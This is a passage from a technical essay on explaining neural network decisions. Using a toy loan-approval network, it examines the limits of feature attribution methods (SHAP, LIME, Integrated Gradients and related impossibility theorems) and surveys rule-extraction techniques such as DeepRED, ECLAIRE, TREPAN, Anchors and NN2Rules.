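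A surrogate centred on one boundary point still describes only one piece of the boundary. P's surrogate, if extended to P's level of debt, would put the limit at seven missed payments, while the lender's limit is four.

### Dividing up the score

Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a payoff among players who earned it together. For a network, the players are the input features and the payoff is the difference between the output and a reference output. Let v(S) be the output when the features in a set S have the applicant's values and all the others have reference values. With n features, the Shapley value of feature i is:

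φ_i = Σ [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)], summed over every set S that doesn't contain i

The first bracket is the share of all possible feature orders in which exactly the features in S come before i. The second is the effect of adding feature i to S.

Suppose the reference is an applicant with no debt and no missed payments, who scores 4. The score stays at 4 with P's debt alone and falls to 3 with P's missed payment alone or with both. Adding the debt changes nothing in either order, and adding the missed payment always subtracts 1, so P's Shapley values are 0 for debt and −1 for the missed payment.

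But P is closer to the boundary along debt (a distance of 2) than along missed payments (a distance of 3). Every applicant in the calculation has a debt of 0 or 1, so the calculation can't detect a penalty that starts at a debt of 2.

SHAP, a popular tool for estimating Shapley values, usually averages over a background set of examples instead of using one reference. If the background applicants are spread evenly over the permitted range, P's values become 2.7 for debt and 1.5 for missed payments, so debt now ranks first. Its value is 2.7 because the average applicant loses 2.7 points to excess debt and P loses none. Both values are positive even though more debt or more missed payments can only hurt P. The values show how P compares with the average applicant, not what would happen if P's circumstances changed.

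### Why the methods disagree

Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2022), in *Which Explanation Should I Choose?*, show that eight attribution methods, including LIME and the gradient methods, all fit a linear model to the network in some neighbourhood of the input. They differ in the neighbourhood and in what the linear model has to match. Six of the eight are:

| Method | Inputs in the neighbourhood | What the linear model matches |
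|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Vanishingly close to the original | Slopes |
| SmoothGrad | Original plus random noise | Slopes |
| C-LIME | Original plus random noise | Outputs |
| Integrated Gradients | On the line from zero to the original | Slopes |
| LIME | Original with some features set to zero | Outputs |
| KernelSHAP | Original with some features set to zero | Outputs |

C-LIME is a variant of LIME for continuous features, and KernelSHAP computes Shapley values by weighted regression. Unlike the version that Laugel and colleagues describe, the LIME in this table switches features on and off. For P, this produces only four applicants, all with debt of at most 1, so no choice of weights could reveal the bend in the boundary.

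Han and colleagues prove a "no free lunch" theorem, which shows that if an explanation fits well in one neighbourhood, there is always another in which its error is at least as large as the worst error of the best possible linear model. The proof finds an input where the explanation does badly and builds a neighbourhood that contains it. In the second loan network, even the best linear formula for the whole permitted range is wrong by up to 1.8. The formula f = 4 − x2 is exact up to a debt of 2 but wrong by 9 at a debt of 5. The theorem does not rule out an accurate explanation of a linear network, because one linear formula can be right everywhere.

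They propose that any method chosen should at least recover the weights of a linear network. The linear lender, f = 10 − 3 × x1 − x2, has weights (−3, −1). For an applicant with debt 2 and one missed payment, the gradient, SmoothGrad and C-LIME all give these weights. LIME, KernelSHAP and Integrated Gradients, with zero as the reference, give (−6, −1) because they multiply each weight by the feature's value. By this test, the first three methods are the better choice for continuous features.

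Han and colleagues also conclude from their experiments that the perturbations used in a test directly determine which method does best. They explained 100 predictions by a network trained on life expectancy data, altered the features that each method ranked lowest, and measured how much the output changed. LIME, KernelSHAP and Integrated Gradients did best when the researchers set those features to zero, while SmoothGrad and the gradient did best when they added noise. The test measured changes in the output, so a method could do well without identifying the features that would change a decision.

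### Equal attributions, opposite behaviour

In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) prove a stronger negative result about methods that are complete and linear, such as SHAP and Integrated Gradients. A method is complete if its scores add up to the difference between the output and the reference output. It is linear if, whenever the output is a sum of separate terms, one per feature, each feature's score depends only on its own term.

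Suppose two lenders use the same term for missed payments but different terms for debt:

- Lender A: 1 − x1
- Lender B: x1 − 1 − 3 × ReLU(x1 − 2)

Both terms are 0 at debt 1 and −3 at debt 4. With a reference debt of 4, any complete and linear method therefore gives debt an attribution of 3 for an applicant with debt 1, whichever lender it explains. Suppose both lenders refuse this applicant with a total score of −0.5. Lender A would approve the applicant with slightly over $5,000 less debt, and lender B with slightly over $5,000 more. All the attributions are identical for the two lenders, so nobody could tell from them whether less or more debt would lead to approval.

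The general proof uses the same construction. It fixes any behaviour near the input, then adjusts the network further away until the attribution takes any desired value. This requires features that vary continuously, a reference with some weight outside the neighbourhood, and a class of networks flexible enough to allow the adjustment, such as ordinary ReLU networks.

Bilodeau and colleagues state the result in terms of a test between two hypotheses, for example that the score rises with debt near the applicant or that it falls. Suppose someone who sees a certain attribution rejects the first hypothesis with probability h. If a network that fits the first hypothesis and a network that fits the second both produce that attribution, the person is right about the first network with probability 1 − h and about the second with probability h. These probabilities add up to 1, as they would if the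 person decided by tossing a coin.

This is a worst-case result over all networks in the class, and training might rarely produce the awkward pairs. To check, the researchers trained ten networks on each of five tabular and three image datasets, and explained 20 test examples for each network. They used the explanations to predict whether raising or lowering a feature would increase the output, and whether the output was sensitive to the feature at all. SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to guessing in almost every case. The gradient, SmoothGrad and LIME sometimes did much better on tabular data, but no method clearly beat guessing on images.

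The first task may be an unfairly harsh test of SHAP and Integrated Gradients, because it takes a high attribution as a sign that raising the feature raises the output. This inference can be wrong even for the linear lender. With a reference debt of 2.5, P's debt of 1 gets a score of +4.5, although more debt always lowers f. Dividing the score by the difference in debt, −1.5, would recover the correct slope of −3. The sign of the difference may also explain why Integrated Gradients generally did better when the baseline set every feature to its minimum, since the difference then can't be negative. But Bilodeau and colleagues point out that practitioners do infer the direction of a feature's effect from its attribution, so the poor results are still relevant.

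They recommend deciding exactly what one wants to know and querying the network directly. One query at debt 4 is enough to show that P could lose approval through debt alone. Ruling out an effect takes far more queries. In their example, checking whether a network depends on a ten-pixel watermark, with over 90% sensitivity and no false alarms, takes about 20,000 queries, even assuming that the output never changes faster than the input.

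*When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (2025) uses learning theory to reach a similar conclusion, that we can learn nothing definite about a potentially complex classifier from an explanation of a single prediction unless we also know that the classifier is simple or the explanation is locally stable. For example, P's gradient of (0, −1) is by itself compatible with a boundary just beyond P. If the lender adds that this gradient holds everywhere within 1 unit of P, f must stay between 2 and 4 there, so the boundary is more than 1 unit away.

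### When stable explanations are impossible

People often want similar applicants to get similar explanations. Fokkema, de Heide and van Erven (2022) prove in *Attribution-based Explanations that Provide Recourse Cannot be Robust* that this can conflict with giving applicants useful advice. They call an attribution recourse sensitive if it points towards a change that the applicant can make and that would achieve their goal, whenever such a change exists.

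Suppose a lender offers starter loans to people with debt of at most 1 and consolidation loans to people with debt of at least 3, and refuses everyone in between. Applicants can change their debt by up to 1.5. A refused applicant with debt below 1.5 can reach approval only by owing less, so the attribution must be negative. One with debt above 2.5 can reach approval only by owing more, so the attribution must be positive. If the attribution varies continuously with debt, it must be zero somewhere between 1.5 and 2.5. But applicants in that range can reach approval by owing either less or more, so a score of zero wrongly suggests that changing their debt won't help.

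The theorem extends this argument to many goals and any number of features. It proves that there is a continuous function on which every attribution method fails, but it doesn't prove this for every network. If these applicants could change their debt by only 0.5, approval would be out of reach at debt 2, so the attribution could safely pass through zero there. Fokkema and colleagues also show that the conflict disappears if the region of the desired answer is convex, because the nearest point in a convex region moves continuously as the applicant's position changes. The second loan network's approval region is convex, so its refused applicants could all get advice that varies continuously. The regions that Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues found in an image network were not convex.

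Fokkema and colleagues would rather give up continuity than useful advice. This seems right, because a jump in the advice can reflect a real change in which part of the boundary the applicant can reach. They also suggest giving applicants a set of directions instead of one. The applicant with debt 2 would then learn that owing either less or more could work.

Explanations can also change when a lender retrains its network. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that when features are strongly correlated, no ranking of them can be faithful, stable and complete, where complete means ranking every pair of features. Suppose a lender records both debt and monthly interest payments, which rise and fall together. One training run might produce a network that relies on debt, and the next an equally accurate network that relies on interest. A ranking then has to change between the two networks,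 be wrong about one of them, or leave the pair unranked. The theorem doesn't rule out a faithful ranking for a single fixed network.

### Features that cannot change the answer

Suppose applicant Q has debt 1 and 4.5 missed payments. The lender refuses Q with a score of −0.5, and no level of debt would change the decision. Yet when SHAP compares Q's score with those of applicants spread evenly over the permitted range, debt gets a larger attribution (2.7) than missed payments (−2.0).

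Marques-Silva and Huang (2023), in *Explainability is NOT a Game*, show that an irrelevant feature can have the largest Shapley value even when the values are computed exactly on the answer itself. They call a feature irrelevant if it belongs to no minimal set of features whose values guarantee the answer. Their example is a decision tree with four features, each 0 or 1. It answers 1 only if feature 1 is 0 and exactly one of the other three is 1. When all four are 0, the answer is 0. Changing feature 1 alone has no effect, while changing any one of the others flips the answer. Feature 1 is irrelevant here, but its Shapley value is 0.17, while the others get −0.12 each.

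Feature 1 gets its score from its effect at inputs other than the one being explained. The Shapley formula's average includes cases in which some of the other features vary freely, and in many of those a value of 0 for feature 1 makes an output of 1 more likely.

The researchers then checked all 65,534 non-constant functions of four such features. In 61.7% of them, an irrelevant feature outranked a relevant one for at least one of the function's 16 inputs. Their counts imply that this happens in at most about 10% of all combinations of function and input, and that an irrelevant feature ranks first in at most 0.2%. Most of these functions also look nothing like a trained network. *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) proves that functions with this problem exist for any number of variables, but doesn't establish how common they are.

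*The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) also finds irrelevant features with larger Shapley values than relevant ones in classifiers for specific datasets. The results were better for the parity5+5 dataset, where the only irrelevant feature scored below several relevant ones.

Marques-Silva and Huang conclude that Shapley values for explanation are "fundamentally flawed", but this conclusion depends on accepting relevance as the standard. Feature 1 does affect the tree's answers once another feature changes, which might matter to someone interested in the tree's overall behaviour. But for someone who wants to know which features keep one particular answer from changing, relevance is the better standard, and Shapley values can badly mislead.

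### Explaining the decision instead of the score

An obvious fix is to compute Shapley values on the decision, with 1 for approval and 0 for refusal. For Q, debt gets 0.19 and missed payments get −0.61. This corrects the ranking, but debt still gets a nonzero score even though it can't change the refusal.

Fernández-Loría and colleagues tried the same remedy on their example with the features A, B and C, where C had the largest score but never affected the decision. The Shapley values computed on the decision were 0 for C and 0.5 each for A and B. They then changed the scoring rule so that the decision is "yes" only when A and B are both 1, and the Shapley values stayed the same. Reversing the decision had required changing both A and B under the old rule, but changing either is enough under the new one. Even values computed on the decision therefore don't show which changes cross the boundary.

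A more thorough remedy changes what the Shapley formula divides up. *The Explanation Game* (2025) traces the errors entirely to the choice of v(S), the value given to a set of features, and replaces it with one inspired by measures of voting power. Suppose v(S) is 1 if the features in S guarantee the answer by themselves, and 0 otherwise. Then Q's missed payments get 1 and Q's debt gets 0. In the decision tree, feature 1 gets 0 and the others get a third each.

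*Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (2026) formally requires a feature's corrected score to be zero exactly when the feature is irrelevant. *Towards trustable SHAP scores* (2024) argues that the corrected scores are at least as hard to compute as the originals, and proposes simple changes to the SHAP tool that achieve some of the desired properties.

However, the corrected scores give little information about distance to the boundary. P needs both features to guarantee approval, since high debt or many missed payments could each lead to refusal. Each feature therefore gets 0.5, even though P is closer to the boundary in debt than in missed payments.

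*Counterfactual Shapley Additive Explanations* (2021) keeps the usual formula but uses counterfactuals as the background, so the scores compare the applicant with similar people who got a different answer. With a single boundary point as the reference, P's scores match those from Integrated Gradients with that point as the baseline. The comparison now involves the boundary, but the scores again depend on which boundary point the program finds. They also omit the most useful part of the counterfactual, how far P's debt would have to rise.

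Fernández-Loría and colleagues don't blame importance scores for these failures, because the people who designed the scores didn't intend them to explain decisions. Shapley values divide a model's score among the features, and some people need that. If the lender sets its interest rates from f, P's Shapley values show how much of the difference between P's rate and a reference applicant's comes from each feature. But none of these lists of scores shows that the lender would accept up to $20,000 more debt from P.

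## How does rule extraction describe decision regions?

An extracted rule consists of conditions on the input features and an answer, for example "approve if debt is below $20,000 and there are fewer than four missed payments". The conditions enclose part of the input space. If the rule is correct, the network gives the stated answer for every input in that part, so no decision boundary runs through it. A set of correct rules that covers every input would describe the decision regions completely. For most networks such a set is too long to read, and shorter sets tend to be wrong near the boundary.

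### Rules and regions

The second lender approves an applicant when f = 4 − 3 × ReLU(x1 − 2) − x2 is positive, where x1 is debt in tens of thousands of dollars and x2 is missed payments. One rule describes its whole approval region:

- approve if x2 is below 4 and 3 × x1 + x2 is below 10

Each condition corresponds to one flat piece of the boundary. Applicant P, who has debt 1 and one missed payment, can read the limit on debt directly from the rule. With one missed payment, the second condition holds until debt reaches 3, so P could borrow almost $20,000 more and still be approved. A rule is also easier to refute than an attribution, because one refused applicant who meets both conditions would disprove the rule.

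A single rule works here because the approval region is convex. Linear conditions joined by "and" always define a convex region. The refusal region isn't convex, so it needs two rules, one for x2 ≥ 4 and one for 3 × x1 + x2 ≥ 10.

El Mekkaoui, Benabbou and Berrado (2023), in *Rule-Extraction Methods from Feedforward Neural Networks*, review the forms that rules can take. Propositional rules usually restrict one feature per condition, so each rule describes a box with sides parallel to the axes. Oblique rules allow weighted sums of features, such as 3 × x1 + x2. M-of-N rules require at least M of N conditions to hold. Most extraction algorithms produce conditions on single features, which are easy to read because the reader can check debt and missed payments separately.

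The review also distinguishes fidelity from accuracy, which is agreement with the true labels. A set of rules can be more accurate than the network and still describe the network poorly.

### Steps along a slanted edge

Rules with one feature per condition can match the boundary piece x2 = 4 exactly, but can only approximate the slanted piece, 3 × x1 + x2 = 10, with a staircase. The table shows the best staircases for one, two and four approval rules, assuming that applicants are spread evenly over the permitted range and that anyone not covered by a rule is refused. The last column counts only applicants with debt between 2 and 3.33 and fewer than four missed payments, the group that contains all the errors.

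| Approval rules | Upper limits on (debt, missed payments) in each rule | Fidelity overall | Fidelity around the slanted edge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (2.67, 4) | 94.7% | 75.0% |
| 2 | (2.33, 4), (3, 2) | 97.3% | 87.5% |
| 4 | (2.17, 4), (2.5, 3), (2.83, 2), (3.17, 1) | 98.7% | 93.8% |

Doubling the number of rules halves the error, so 99.9% fidelity requires 54 rules. The single rule approves an applicant with debt 2.6 and three missed payments, whom the lender refuses. It also refuses an applicant with debt 3 and no missed payments, whom the lender approves.

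The rules are less accurate closer to the edge. If two applicants are just on either side of the slanted edge, the lender approves one and refuses the other, but the staircase puts both on the same side, except at the few points where a step crosses the edge. For applicants close enough to the edge, the rules are right about half the time, however many steps there are. A small change matters most for these applicants, but there are too few of them to affect the average accuracy much.

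The staircase does preserve some information about the edge. A reader could notice from the four rules that each extra missed payment lowers the permitted debt by about $3,300, which is the correct trade-off, but could not learn this from the single rule.

The more misleading of two rules can also have the higher average fidelity. The lender would approve every applicant who meets the rule "approve if debt is below 2 and missed payments are below 4". This rule covers 75% of approved applicants, and its fidelity is 89.3% if we count everyone it doesn't cover as refused. The single rule in the table has a higher fidelity, 94.7%, but it approves some applicants whom the lender would refuse.

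Corbett-Clark (1998), in *Explanation from Neural Networks*, considers axis-aligned rules "intrinsically poor" at describing network boundaries. He converts the boundary into explicit flat pieces, then describes the regions by their distance from a typical example, which is the sum of the differences in each feature. Such a rule encloses a diamond instead of a box, so its sides can slant. In the loan network, the condition 3 × |x1 − 2| + x2 < 4 encloses a region around an applicant with debt 2 and no missed payments. The right side of this region coincides with the whole slanted edge, but the region leaves out many approved applicants with less debt.

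Older experiments that Corbett-Clark reviews show how quickly the number of boxes grows. Thrun extracted rules from a five-input network that judged whether the tip of a robot arm was above a table. His method accepted a rule only if it could prove that the network always gave the same answer. Ten rules covered 30.2% of the space within the arm's reach, and 10,000 rules covered 84.4%. On a problem with only two features, Filer and Austin needed 947 boxes to reach 88% accuracy, while the network reached 96%.

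### Reading the units

Andrews, Diederich and Tickle proposed the standard classification of extraction methods in 1995. *Decompositional* methods derive rules from individual units and then combine those rules. *Pedagogical* methods treat the network as a black box and learn rules from its outputs. *Eclectic* methods use some internal information but produce rules that link inputs directly to outputs.

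Researchers don't always apply these categories the same way. El Mekkaoui and colleagues class the M-of-N method as decompositional, while Espinosa Zarlenga, Shams and Jamnik (2021) class it as eclectic in *Efficient Decompositional Rule Extraction for Deep Neural Networks*.

Fu's KT method, short for "knowledgetron", is a typical decompositional method from the 1990s. It works on networks with discrete inputs and smooth S-shaped units, which it treats as on-off switches:

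1. For each hidden unit, find the combinations of inputs whose weights are enough to turn it on or off.
2. Write each combination as a rule, with a temporary symbol for the unit's state.
3. Repeat this for every layer.
4. Substitute the rules into one another until the temporary symbols disappear.
5. Drop conditions until accuracy on the training data changes significantly.

Suppose a unit has three yes-or-no inputs: no steady job, no savings and a recent missed payment. Each adds 2 to the unit's sum, and the unit turns on when the sum exceeds 3. Any two are enough, so KT produces three rules, one for each pair. With ten such inputs, any five of which were enough, KT would need 252 rules. A unit with n yes-or-no inputs can have up to 2^n combinations to check.

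According to Corbett-Clark, KT's rules were more accurate than Quinlan's decision tree program C4.5 at telling iris species apart, and equally accurate on two medical problems. Five rules were enough for the irises, but Fu did not report how many were needed for the medical problems.

Towell and Shavlik's M-of-N method shortens lists of extracted rules. It groups similar weights, replaces each group with its average, removes groups that make little difference, retrains the units' biases and treats each unit as either on or off. A unit that turns on when at least five of its ten inputs are on then needs only one rule, "at least 5 of these 10". In a related experiment on DNA sequences, Craven and Shavlik found that it took far fewer M-of-N rules than ordinary rules to match a network equally closely.

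Averaging and removing weights changes the network, however. Corbett-Clark points out that nobody measures how much it changes, so the rules have no guaranteed relationship to the original network. The method also requires yes-or-no inputs and a network built from existing rules.

Other researchers simplify the network before extracting rules. Setiono pruned a network for a DNA task from 1,220 weights to 16 and one for sonar signals from 186 to 15. He then extracted 16 rules for the DNA task and 8 for the sonar task, with about the same accuracy as the networks. Bologna designed networks in which each hidden unit is an on-off switch that depends on a single input. The decision boundary of such a network is always parallel to the input axes, so boxes can describe it without a staircase approximation. The rules may then be faithful, but they describe a network that was pruned or designed to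 make rule extraction easier.

### From layer to layer

DeepRED (2016) extended decompositional extraction to networks with several hidden layers. It first uses a decision tree, which classifies an input by a series of threshold tests, to predict the network's output from the last hidden layer. This gives rules such as "if unit 3 is above 0.5 and unit 7 is below 1.2, then approve". DeepRED then uses more trees to replace each condition with rules about the previous layer, and repeats this until the rules refer only to the input features.

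This replacement multiplies the number of rules. Suppose a rule has three conditions and four rules replace each one. Every combination of replacements gives a new rule, so one rule becomes 64. The number multiplies again at the next layer.

ECLAIRE, the algorithm of Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues, avoids the multiplication by replacing all the conditions of a rule at once:

1. Run the network on the training inputs and record its answers.
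2. For each hidden layer, fit a tree that predicts these answers from the layer's values, and read off its rules.
3. For each rule, mark every training input as meeting all its conditions or not.
4. Fit a second tree that predicts this mark from the input features.
5. Turn each path that ends in "meets the conditions" into a final rule, with the answer of the original rule.
6. Pool the rules from all layers and decide each new input by majority vote.

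Rule extraction that uses the hidden layer still needs steps, because the boundary there can slant too. In the loan network, the hidden-layer boundary is the slanted line 3 × h1 + h2 = 4. A tree might produce the rule "approve if h1 is below 0.67 and h2 is below 4". Since h1 is ReLU(x1 − 2), this becomes "approve if debt is below 2.67 and missed payments are below 4", the single rule from the table above.

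Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues compared ECLAIRE with a version of DeepRED that uses a newer decision tree program, and with a plain decision tree fitted to the network's predictions on the training inputs. Each cell gives the fidelity, number of rules and run time, averaged over five splits of the data.

| Task | Plain tree | DeepRED variant | ECLAIRE |
|---|---|---|---|
| XOR | 53.0%, 1 rule, 0.2 s | 88.1%, 9,150 rules, 391 s | 91.4%, 87 rules, 4 s |
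| Breast cancer, receptor type | 93.0%, 22 rules, 21 s | 92.3%, 4,141 rules, 329 s | 94.7%, 48 rules, 61 s |
| Breast cancer, tissue type | 89.3%, 13 rules, 17 s | 89.3%, 599 rules, 523 s | 89.4%, 30 rules, 54 s |
| Particle detection (MAGIC) | 85.4%, 58 rules, 3 s | 81.0%, 5,143 rules, 708 s | 87.4%, 396 rules, 58 s |
| Particle detection (MiniBooNE) | 94.1%, 151 rules, 87 s | 86.4%, 263 rules, 3,983 s | 94.6%, 1,485 rules, 2,931 s |
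| Letter recognition | 60.3%, 468 rules, 5 s | 4.1%, 16,203 rules, 2,849 s | 55.7%, 1,219 rules, 473 s |

ECLAIRE clearly improves on DeepRED and is much more consistent. On the XOR task, the standard deviation of DeepRED's rule count was about 16,000, larger than the average, while ECLAIRE's was 16. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues attribute DeepRED's variation to the multiplication, which turns small differences between trees into large differences between rule sets.

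ECLAIRE compares less favourably with the plain tree. Outside XOR, it gained at most 2 percentage points of fidelity and used 2 to 10 times as many rules. It did worse on letters, which have 26 classes, unless the input features were added as an extra layer. The claim that ECLAIRE consistently outperforms ordinary rule learning is therefore too strong. The tissue-type result is hard to interpret because 91.3% of those samples belong to one class, and a single rule that always predicts that class might agree with the network about as often as ECLAIRE's rules do.

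XOR gives the strongest support for reading the hidden layers. Each input has ten features between 0 and 1, and the label depends on whether exactly one of the first two exceeds 0.5. Splitting on either feature alone doesn't separate the classes, so the plain tree failed to learn the task. But it had only the training set of about 1,000 inputs. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues acknowledge that trees can learn the task from a large enough dataset, and anyone who can query the network can create one. ECLAIRE also produced 87 rules, when four are enough to state the task exactly.

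### Querying the network

Craven and Shavlik's TREPAN, from the mid-1990s, grows a decision tree from a neural network's classifications, and each path through the finished tree is a rule. As the tree divides the inputs, fewer training examples remain in each branch, so TREPAN generates additional inputs that belong to the branch and has the network classify them. These inputs help it place splits where training examples are scarce, but the splits still follow the axes if each tests one feature.

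TREPAN describes the whole network, while two methods from 2018 query the network to write a rule for a single decision. Anchors, by Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, searches for a short rule that covers the input. The network must give the same answer for a high share of altered inputs that meet the rule, for example 95%. Anchors tests candidate rules by running the network on samples that meet their conditions.

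If the altered applicants are spread evenly over the permitted range, we can follow the search for P:

- "Missed payments below 4" covers applicants of whom 53% get approval.
- "Debt below 2" covers applicants of whom 80% get approval.
- Together, the conditions guarantee approval.

The 95% target allows a looser rule, such as "debt below 2.58 and missed payments below 4", whose exceptions all lie in one corner beside the slanted edge. An applicant in that corner would get a rule with 95% precision that doesn't apply to anyone nearby with slightly more debt. Raising the target removes more of the corner, but the method then needs more samples to confirm the rule's precision.

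Guidotti and colleagues' LORE also describes what would change the answer. As El Mekkaoui and colleagues explain, it creates inputs similar to P with a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly mixes and alters candidates and keeps the most suitable ones. It then fits a decision tree to the network's answers on these inputs. P's path through the tree gives the rule for approval, and nearby paths that end in refusal give counterfactual rules.

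Suppose the tree for P splits at debt 2.67 and at four missed payments. The counterfactual rule for debt would be "refuse if debt is 2.67 or more", but P's debt could actually reach almost 3 before the lender refused. The rule describes the tree's boundary, and P can't tell how far that is from the lender's boundary without asking the lender again.

### Exact rules and their length

Some conversions to rules reproduce the network's every answer. *NN2Rules* (Lal and Mithal, 2022) does this for ReLU networks with categorical inputs, after dividing any numerical features into ranges. The program finds the combinations of feature values that turn each first-layer unit on or off, and stores the unit's linear formula with each combination. It then combines these lists layer by layer until the output, where it keeps the combinations that give a positive score.

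Rules can describe a decision region exactly much more easily when the features take discrete values. If the second lender's two features could only be whole numbers from 0 to 5, there would be 36 possible applicants, and the lender would approve 13 of them. Two rules would cover exactly those 13: debt of at most 2 with at most three missed payments, and debt of 3 with no missed payments. The rules' staircase boundary would misclassify no one because it can pass between the possible applicants.

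NN2Rules would produce 13 rules for this lender, because each condition specifies a single value and the features always come in the same order. Lal and Mithal acknowledge that the fixed order splits rules into smaller ones.

They tested it on four datasets, with networks of only nine hidden units. The table compares the full list, which has a fidelity of 100%, with a shorter list of the rules that apply to at least one training example. They don't report run times.

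| Dataset | Rules in full list | Rules in shorter list | Fidelity of shorter list | Its fidelity where the network is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income above $50,000 | 12,802 | 553 | 99.2% | 98.2% |
| Contraceptive use | 2,064 | 134 | 95.9% | 93.3% |
| Nursery admission | 280 | 242 | 98.5% | 53.1% |
| Acceptable cars | 182 | 163 | 94.5% | 53.8% |

For income, the full list is about seven times as long as a list of the distinct positive training examples. It is too long for a person to read, but a program could search it for the rule behind a particular decision.

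The last column, which shows agreement on the network's errors, matters more for the boundary. The shorter list for cars agrees with the network on 94.5% of test cases but only 53.8% of its errors. A simplified TREPAN agrees on 95.1% of test cases and 38.5% of errors. Yousefzadeh and O'Leary found that misclassified inputs tend to lie close to the boundary, where the staircase also fails. With two classes, a rule that disagrees with the network about one of its errors gives the correct label, so these lists describe the task better than they describe the network's mistakes. However, the car percentages in the last column are all multiples of 1/13, so there may have been only 13 errors.

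Exact conversion is also possible for continuous features. Chu and colleagues (2018) convert a ReLU network into its linear pieces, which are the network's activation regions, and Aytekin (2022) converts one into a decision tree. For the second lender, the tree first tests whether debt exceeds 2. If debt is 2 or less, the lender approves applicants with fewer than four missed payments. If debt is above 2, the lender approves those with 3 × x1 + x2 below 10.

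In a larger network, each test checks whether one hidden unit is on. The test usually involves every feature, and its weights depend on the outcomes of the tests for earlier layers. In Barua and colleagues' larger spam network, the training emails occupied 1,981 regions. Describing a region takes up to 28 conditions, one per hidden unit, with 57 weights each, so a list for these regions alone could contain about 3 million numbers. The list would be exact, but over a thousand times longer than a list of the network's own weights, which number fewer than 2,000.

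Approximate rule sets avoid this by leaving out what contributes little to the average. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues found that using half of the training data for extraction cut the number of rules and the run time by about half, while fidelity fell by no more than 0.5 points. A smaller rule set is easier to use, but it could miss a whole section of the boundary and lose only 0.5 points of fidelity if few examples lie near that section.

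### Starting from attributions

Attributions can guide rule extraction towards the features or places that matter. The idea dates from at least 1990, when Baba, Enbutu and Yoda proposed a causal index. El Mekkaoui and colleagues describe the index as the result of multiplying the weights along each path from an input to an output and adding up the products. For the second loan network, the index is −3 for debt and −1 for missed payments. These values match the normal vector of the slanted edge, but rules of the form "if debt is large, refuse" don't include the level at which debt starts to count.

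HYPINV, a 2007 method by Saad and Wunsch, moves an input along the gradient to the decision boundary, then uses the gradient there to write a linear condition. From P, it reaches the boundary at four missed payments and gives the condition "x2 below 4". From an applicant with debt 2.5 and one missed payment, it gives "3 × x1 + x2 below 10". These two starting points are enough to recover the exact rule for this lender. A boundary with thousands of pieces would need thousands of starting points, and the conditions would involve all the features.

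Sushil, Šuster and Daelemans (2018) applied saliency to text in *Rule induction for global explanation of trained models*. They trained a network with two hidden layers of 100 units to sort newsgroup posts into space, medicine, electronics and cryptography. For each post, they calculated the gradient of the chosen class's output with respect to each word's value, multiplied it by that value, and kept only the sign. The result is 1 if the word supports the chosen class, −1 if the word counts against it, and 0 if the word is absent or has no effect. They selected the 1,000 most informative of 30,346 words and used RIPPER, a rule-learning program, to predict the network's answers from the signs.

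One rule assigns a post to electronics if "circuit" has the value 1, and it was right for all 32 posts it covered. Another requires −1 for "just" and 1 for "use", a combination that a list of important words leaves out. This second rule was right for all 24 posts it covered.

The rules had an average precision of 0.95 and recall of 0.69, for a combined F-score of 0.80. When a rule assigned a post to a class, it nearly always matched the network's classification, but the rules missed almost a third of the posts that the network put in each class. High precision with lower recall is a sensible balance for this kind of explanation, because a reader can rely on a rule where it applies.

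However, the score may be too high. Sushil and colleagues ran RIPPER many times and chose the rules that matched the network best. They also appear to have fitted and scored the rules on the same posts, because the total number of posts that the electronics rules cover is almost exactly the size of the test set. Finally, the gradients are those for the class that the network chose, so their signs already carry information about the answer that the rules are supposed to predict.

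A condition such as "just = −1" depends on the gradient as well as the text, so a reader has to run the network and calculate the gradient to check whether a new post meets it. The rules summarise which words worked together in the network's decisions, but they don't define a region that someone could identify from the words alone.

### Deep networks and recent work

El Mekkaoui and colleagues found 81 distinct rule extraction methods in 89 papers, the earliest from 1988. Of these methods, 78 explain a whole network and 3 explain single decisions. Most were designed for shallow networks with no more than three hidden layers. Methods that search for combinations of inputs, or produce rules for each unit, need a great deal of computation as networks grow.

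Decompositional methods also assume that each unit stands for something meaningful and is either on or off. In most networks, many units together represent each concept and each unit helps represent many concepts, so a rule for a single unit may mean nothing to a person, and faster computers wouldn't change that. ECLAIRE partly avoids the problem by fitting trees to a whole layer at once, and Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues used it on a network with five hidden layers.

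For deep networks, the review recommends fitting simple models to the network's outputs. This works with any architecture, but it loses the main advantage of having the weights, which is knowing how the network behaves between the sampled inputs.

In *Deriving Equivalent Symbol-Based Decision Models from Feedforward Neural Networks*, Seidel and Borghoff (2025) trace the values of a network's units for each input, turn each trace into a decision path and combine the paths into a tree. Their prototype also handles convolutional networks. A tree made this way covers only the patterns that the traced inputs produce. In Barua and colleagues' spam network, many test emails fell in regions that contained no training emails, so a tree traced from the training set would have had no path for them.

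In *From MLPs to Logic*, a 2026 workshop paper, Alsowail, Ho and Mackie took the simpler route that the review recommends. They fitted a decision tree to a network that diagnoses breast cancer from 30 measurements, and obtained 14 rules. The network was 94% accurate and the rules were 89% accurate. The researchers then tested removing each rule, pair and triplet, a total of 469 combinations. Removing one triplet raised the rules' accuracy to 92%. Selecting rules by their Shapley values, with rules instead of features as the players, achieved the same accuracy with only four rules. On a larger diabetes dataset, eight of 31 rules reached 73% accuracy, compared with 77% for the network.

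Four rules are few enough for a doctor to check, but these figures measure agreement with the diagnoses, not with the network. Alsowail and colleagues define fidelity and list it among their measures, but don't report its value. If the network is right on 94% of cases and the rules are right on 92% of the same cases, they could disagree on between 2% and 14% of them. Deleting rules to improve accuracy could also move the rules further from the network's boundary.

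The paper describes the translation as exact in its list of contributions, but later explains that only the step from the tree to the rules is exact. It also converts the selected rules into a new network that is guaranteed to follow them. That guarantee is useful if the hospital uses the new network, but it doesn't apply to the original network, whose boundary the tree only approximated.

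## Can an explanation be proved correct up to the boundary?

For a ReLU network, a solver can prove that certain feature values guarantee the network's answer, whatever values the other features take. An explanation proved this way has no exceptions among the inputs it covers, whereas a rule fitted to samples may have undiscovered ones. The region it covers can still end well short of the decision boundary, and the proofs can take hours per image, even on networks that are small by current standards.

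### Sufficient reasons and contrastive explanations

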